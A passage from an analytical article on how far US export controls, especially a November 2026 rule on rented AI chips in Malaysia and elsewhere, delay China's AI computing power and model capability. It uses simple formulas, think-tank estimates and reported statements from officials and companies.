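An alert is only useful if someone can investigate it. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would not fully solve the problem, so they want BIS to start accrediting private auditors.

BIS also has few people abroad. In 2023 a single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 55 approved data-centre projects in operation, according to The Vanguard USA, so an officer visiting one a week would need about a year to see them all. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but the Justice Department usually needs another government's help to make an arrest.

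Taiwan's own law requires permits to export strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Many server makers have staff and factories on the island, so its prosecutors can reach witnesses and documents. But the main charges in the B300 case were breach of trust and forgery rather than export violations.

Singapore's police have to rely on laws against fraud and false declarations, which cover a buyer who lied to a supplier in Singapore even if the chips went elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that on 12 November 2026 Singapore's authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States during their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

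Malaysia has the most data centres to watch and, until recently, had little information about them. It requires permits for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, but not for imports. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a new law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Companies planning new data centres would also have to identify the operators and locations, according to bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

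The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the disclosure requirement for Malaysian data centres will apply only to chips under US export controls. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, partly because many operators had signed confidentiality agreements. A separate data-centre bill is due in parliament in 2027.

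Johari did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. If the law requires only a chip count, an operator could send a B300 to China, put an old A100 in its place and still report the right number.

Malaysian enforcement also depends on evidence from abroad. Johari said on 12 November that some data centre tenants had imported chips and re-exported them. Six days later he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had done this in violation of US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Both statements could be true if the ministry had heard about the re-exports but had not seen documents. He wanted the shipping manifests before taking action, adding, "We cannot simply accuse." An alert with a chip's serial number, buyer and last confirmed location could help Malaysian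 officials find those manifests if BIS shared it with them.

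## How much the controls delay, taken together

Even a control that works exactly as BIS intends may reduce China's computing power only slightly if developers can get the same chips, or good enough ones, some other way. They can use Chinese-made chips, licensed imports, smuggled chips or rented ones, and China's computing power is the sum of all four.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, modelled this sum in October 2026 and put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews. Rented chips would supply about 24% of that by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. Smuggled chips supply another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Chinese-made chips and lawful imports would make up the remaining 2.6 million or so.

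An official Chinese figure is close to this. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that China had 2,592 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) of AI computing power at the end of September. If officials measured it at 16 bits, that is also about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The match may be partly luck, since the official total could include smuggled chips.

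### Allowing for replacement

To estimate what a control costs China, we need to know how much computing power comes by that route, how much of it the control stops, and how much buyers replace from elsewhere:

**share of total lost = route's share × fraction stopped × fraction not replaced**

Take the November 2026 rule on rented chips, which supply about a fifth of China's computing power by ChinaTalk's estimate. Suppose the rule stops 60% of rentals and customers replace a quarter of what they lose, which leaves 75% unreplaced:

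**20% × 60% × 75% = 9%**

China would lose 720,000 (60%) of its 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents and replace 180,000, for a net loss of 540,000, or 75% of the initial loss. Both percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured either.

How long a 9% loss sets China back depends on how fast its computing power is growing. If the total doubles every year:

**delay in months = 12 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share lost))**

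If China's total computing power doubles every year, China would make up a 9% loss in 1.6 months. Doubling is a reasonable assumption, since IFP expects the total to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The official Chinese figure grew faster, by 146% in a year, and at that rate China would make up the same loss in about 1.3 months.

| Change to the example | Share of total lost | Delay |
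|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1.6 months |
| Rented chips are a third of the total | 15% | 2.8 months |
| The rule stops 20% of rentals | 3% | 0.5 months |
| The rule stops 90% of rentals | 13.5% | 2.5 months |
| Customers replace three quarters | 3% | 0.5 months |
| Customers replace nothing | 12% | 2.2 months |
| A third rented, 90% stopped, nothing replaced | 30% | 6.2 months |

Because the three inputs are multiplied together, doubling any one doubles the share lost, but some are more uncertain than others. Recent estimates of the rented share range from a fifth to a third, and the higher figure covers only computing power that can train the most advanced models. The fraction stopped and the fraction not replaced could each be wrong by a factor of four. Enforcement and replacement therefore affect the result more than a better count of rented chips would.

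Controls on different routes also strengthen each other. If customers planned to replace the lost quarter entirely with smuggled chips, and customs officers and prosecutors stopped half of them, China's loss would rise from 9% to 10.5%. If BIS instead approved a large batch of licensed chips, the loss could disappear.

For smuggling, the formula should use the smuggled share of new chips rather than of the whole stock. Stopping all smuggling would slow the growth of China's computing power but would not remove chips already in Chinese data centres. By contrast, a rental control can reduce the computing power China has today, because an operator in Johor can cut off a customer who is already using its chips.

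### ChinaTalk's estimate of six months

ChinaTalk modelled the effect of the rental rule in November 2026, and its headline estimate was a delay of about six months. The delay is how much later China reaches a given level of computing power than it would have without the rule. If China would have reached some level in March but reaches it in June under the rule, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including those rented abroad, because developers need large clusters to train leading models.

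ChinaTalk also estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing power the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. If that holds across the whole range, a six-month delay would mean the rule stops somewhat more than half of Chinese rentals.

That is a longer delay than the simple formula gives. Ten percentage points of a third is 3.3% of the total, worth about 0.6 months if computing power doubles every year. The rule of thumb would match the formula if rentals would otherwise have grown to about 60% of the computing power in large clusters by 2028, or if that computing power grew by only 50% a year. Some mixture of the two is plausible. IFP expected rented chips to supply 31% of China's total by the end of 2027, up from 24% a year earlier, so the rental rule may prevent more rentals than it ends.

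The biggest uncertainty is what ChinaTalk calls the rule's reach, which accounts for about half the spread in its results. Reach depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many BIS approves anyway, and how many continue through companies that hide their Chinese customers. Suppose the rule covers 95% of rentals, BIS approves a fifth of those, and a quarter of the rest leak through:

**95% × 80% × 75% = 57%**

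These numbers are invented, but they show how a rule with almost complete coverage can end up stopping little more than half of rentals.

ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all the visible Chinese rentals that matter for training. Its main worry about coverage is the exemption for commercial recommender systems, because a video company appears to be the main customer at the two largest sites in Johor. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk's podcast that a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

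Approvals are harder to predict. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not said what factors it will weigh when reviewing them under the data-centre control. ChinaTalk questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all, because President Trump pressured Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang, who had resigned during the scandal over diverted chips.

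The model leaves out the rule's tighter controls on foundries, which could also prevent Chinese companies from getting chips they design themselves and have made abroad. If those controls reduce the supply of these chips, the total delay will be longer than six months.

Forecasters disagree about how much rentals would have grown without the rule. SemiAnalysis had predicted that the large Chinese cloud companies would double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. IFP expected remote access to grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, since newer chips do more work per watt, but if growth were as slow as SemiAnalysis predicted, the rule would prevent less of it.

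They seem closer on how well the rule will work. In Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis says he expects it to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". Industry insiders quoted there say Chinese companies are looking for data centres in the United States and Europe they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China. The insiders expect that clusters large enough to train new models will be hard to find this way. That suggests the companies will replace a much smaller share of the computing power they use for training than of the power they use to run finished models.

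### Chips the United States agreed to sell

BIS could undo much of this effect with its own licences. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). They were Nvidia H200s and AMD's roughly comparable MI325Xs.

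These chips are less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell generation but far better than the chips the United States previously let China buy. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calculated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than any chip China could make. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the 879,000 approved chips are over one and a half times the example's net loss of 540,000 H100-equivalents.

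Only a small share of the more than 879,000 AI chips that the US approved for China seem to have arrived. The released records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but had received none. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

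Sales rose later in the year. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s sold to China in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon*. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, twice as many as Grunewald estimated had entered mainland China by November. Buyers reportedly hold a large number of H200s in Hong Kong, which could explain the difference. Nvidia has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those BIS had approved.

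These low numbers are due in large part to China's own policy. Its government has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make companies use domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States blocked sales in April 2025. When the United States lifted its block in July, China similarly restricted H20 imports itself. We therefore can't attribute all of China's shortage to American controls.

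China also has some computing power in reserve, because Beijing can let the chips in Hong Kong cross the border if the rental rule hurts more than it expected. For example, BIS approved Tencent's full request for 150,000 chips, more than the roughly 100,000 the company had planned to lease from Oracle. If the leased chips were of the same generation, the approved purchases could replace the whole lease, provided that Nvidia resumed shipments and China let the chips in.

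Alibaba did less well, getting approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested. Together, Alibaba and ByteDance sought 1.12 million H200s for South-East Asia, which ChinaTalk calculates would have added about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply. BIS returned those applications without action.

BIS let Alibaba buy chips for use in China, where American officials can't inspect them, but gave it no licence for Malaysia, where inspections might be possible. This makes more sense if BIS mainly wanted to limit the total number of chips than if it wanted to keep them where someone can check them, since the foreign data centres would have needed far more.

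Another criticism of the approvals is that more than 30% of the chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to China's military, although Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were not formally on the list when BIS approved their purchases. The committee also says some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. If they are fronts, issuing licences through them could supply smugglers even as controls on another route tighten.

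### What China can make

Chinese-made chips could in principle replace everything else. Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed much higher output, of 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It calculated that even then Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output would grow faster. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, reported by ServerNews, is below 4%.

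The main shortage is probably memory rather than processors. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected that SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, could produce several million Ascend dies a year if the proportion that work rose slightly. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI considers its scarcity the main obstacle. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making HBM3, a type that South Korean suppliers were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

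One control also strengthens another here. American limits on memory and chipmaking equipment make it harder for a developer who loses access to a cluster in Johor to replace it with Huawei chips, even though the limits don't directly affect the cluster.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking very large numbers of them. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of AI data centres that would use 80% domestic chips. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) warns that limited chip production could delay the network past its 2028 target.

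DeepSeek may provide the best test of whether Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training. People familiar with the matter say it has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. If DeepSeek uses them for most of the training and the model is good, developers could replace more of their rentals than the chips' weak specifications suggest, though still only as many as Huawei's production allows. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

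### Computing power and capability

A six-month delay in computing power can set Chinese models back by less than six months. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that its best models are only about 6.5 months ahead. IFP calculated that a 16-fold advantage would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close roughly half of that gap (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*).

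We can use those figures for a rough conversion. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the American advantage is worth about 3.25 months of capability. If China's computing power doubles every year, a six-month delay costs it half a doubling:

**0.5 × 3.25 ≈ 1.6 months**

If distillation continues to recover half, the effect on capability falls to about 0.8 months. Without distillation, the 9% loss in the earlier example would delay capability by about two weeks. This assumes that small changes follow the same pattern as the whole 16-fold gap, which nobody has shown, and that the chips in ChinaTalk's model translate directly into training. The estimate is good enough to show that a delay measured in months of computing power can differ from the delay in capability.

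The difference has several causes. A developer that follows others can learn which methods work without paying for all the failed experiments. It can copy some abilities through distillation, and better algorithms let it do more with the chips it has.

It can also move chips from serving customers to training. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot accepts, reportedly to free up chips for training. A Chinese official expects running finished models to take 85% of the country's AI computing power by 2030. If that were already the split, a country could lose 9% of its computing power without reducing training, by cutting only the computing power that serves users. In practice, the lost chips may be in the large clusters that training needs.

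The controls may limit how widely Chinese companies can sell their models more than they limit how good those models are, because serving many users takes many chips, even with a copied model. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting usage after another release. Both happened before the rental rule, so they are evidence of an existing shortage rather than of the rule's effect.

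A national average also hides large differences between companies. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than some competitors. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing power. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but smaller developers have neither the stockpiles nor the profits to wait out a shortage.

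Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. These statements are better evidence than anonymous predictions, although a shortage is also a convenient way to explain slow progress to investors.

The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence. Zhipu was expected to release the model in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule. One source told Reuters that the rental rule could push the release into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a week, and existing operators have until February to get a licence, so something else must have caused at least part of the delay, possibly newer defences against distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks these defences will have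 an earlier effect, by slowing updates to existing models, while limits on rented chips will mainly affect the long training runs behind new flagship models.

### Whether the controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls delay China only briefly and create a stronger competitor. A Chinese developer has little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips if it can buy Nvidia's. When the controls prevent that, it has to buy from Huawei, and its money and engineers help Huawei improve. Once Huawei's chips are good enough, it can sell them abroad too. Jensen Huang made this argument in 2025, complaining that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" and that protecting Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times.

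Some events of 2026 fit this argument. Huawei has brought forward the launch of the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, by nine months to early 2027. Alibaba says it will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its V5 model. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter controls could speed up China's chip development by making the country's technology companies take it more seriously, though she expects progress to "take a while".

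China's limits on imports of the H20 and H200 are the best evidence against the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. If that argument were right, the Chinese government should have welcomed both chips, or at least tolerated them. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, concludes that China has already decided not to depend on democratic countries' technology.

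This evidence makes a stronger case against loosening the controls now than for having imposed them. The 2022 controls may have helped persuade Beijing that it needed its own chips, and selling H200s to China four years later would not reverse that decision. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have advanced if Nvidia had kept selling its best chips in China.

For the rental rule to backfire on computing power alone, China would need about 40% more Chinese-designed computing power at the end of 2027 than IFP forecast, on top of the replacement already in the calculation. IFP expected China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents by then, 65% of them from American designs, which leaves about 3.1 million from Chinese ones. With the same 60% and 75% as before, China would lose about 1.26 million of the 2.8 million it was expected to rent. Making that much extra looks very unlikely by the end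 of 2027 while most of CXMT's memory is unusable, but it is much easier to imagine by 2030.

Lost sales to China have cost Nvidia money but have not stopped it from growing. Its $2.4 billion of H200 sales to China were about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter, which implies a total of about $109 billion. If Nvidia won all of a $50 billion Chinese market, those sales would equal about 11% of a year's data-centre revenue at that quarterly rate. As long as other customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply, it can sell them the chips it can't sell to China. The loss would become more serious if demand fell or if Chinese developers stopped writing software for Nvidia's chips.

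The rental rule affects sales that the earlier controls allowed, because American companies supply the chips in foreign data centres. Banks are already reconsidering loans to Aolani Cloud for Nvidia chips meant for ByteDance. Host countries could also lose investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that large cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it for Chinese customers. Malaysia has told its operators to follow the American rules, but its government may cooperate less if the promised investment does not come.

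Another version of the argument is that Chinese developers learn to build more efficient models because chips are scarce, as DeepSeek did when it trained strong models with much less computing power than its American competitors used. Efficiency makes the controls less effective but doesn't cancel them, because American developers can use the same methods on far more chips, particularly when Chinese developers publish their work. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba say that research has repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of computing shortages, so efficiency has not solved their problem so far.

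The best argument for accepting these costs is that even a temporary lead can be useful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that American companies can slow down to deal with the dangers of AI only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese developers would overtake them if they slowed down more. On this view, each month that the controls delay Chinese developers gives American companies another month they could use to test a system or improve its safeguards without losing the lead.

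Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, doubts that the lead will serve this purpose. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. In practice, she writes, the answer seems to be "the larger, the better". Chinese models have trailed in evaluations throughout the past year, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up or even winning.

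A better estimate of the delay would not easily answer her objection. One or two extra months would be enough for a longer round of safety tests before a release. But American companies would have to choose to use the time that way, and they are also competing with each other.
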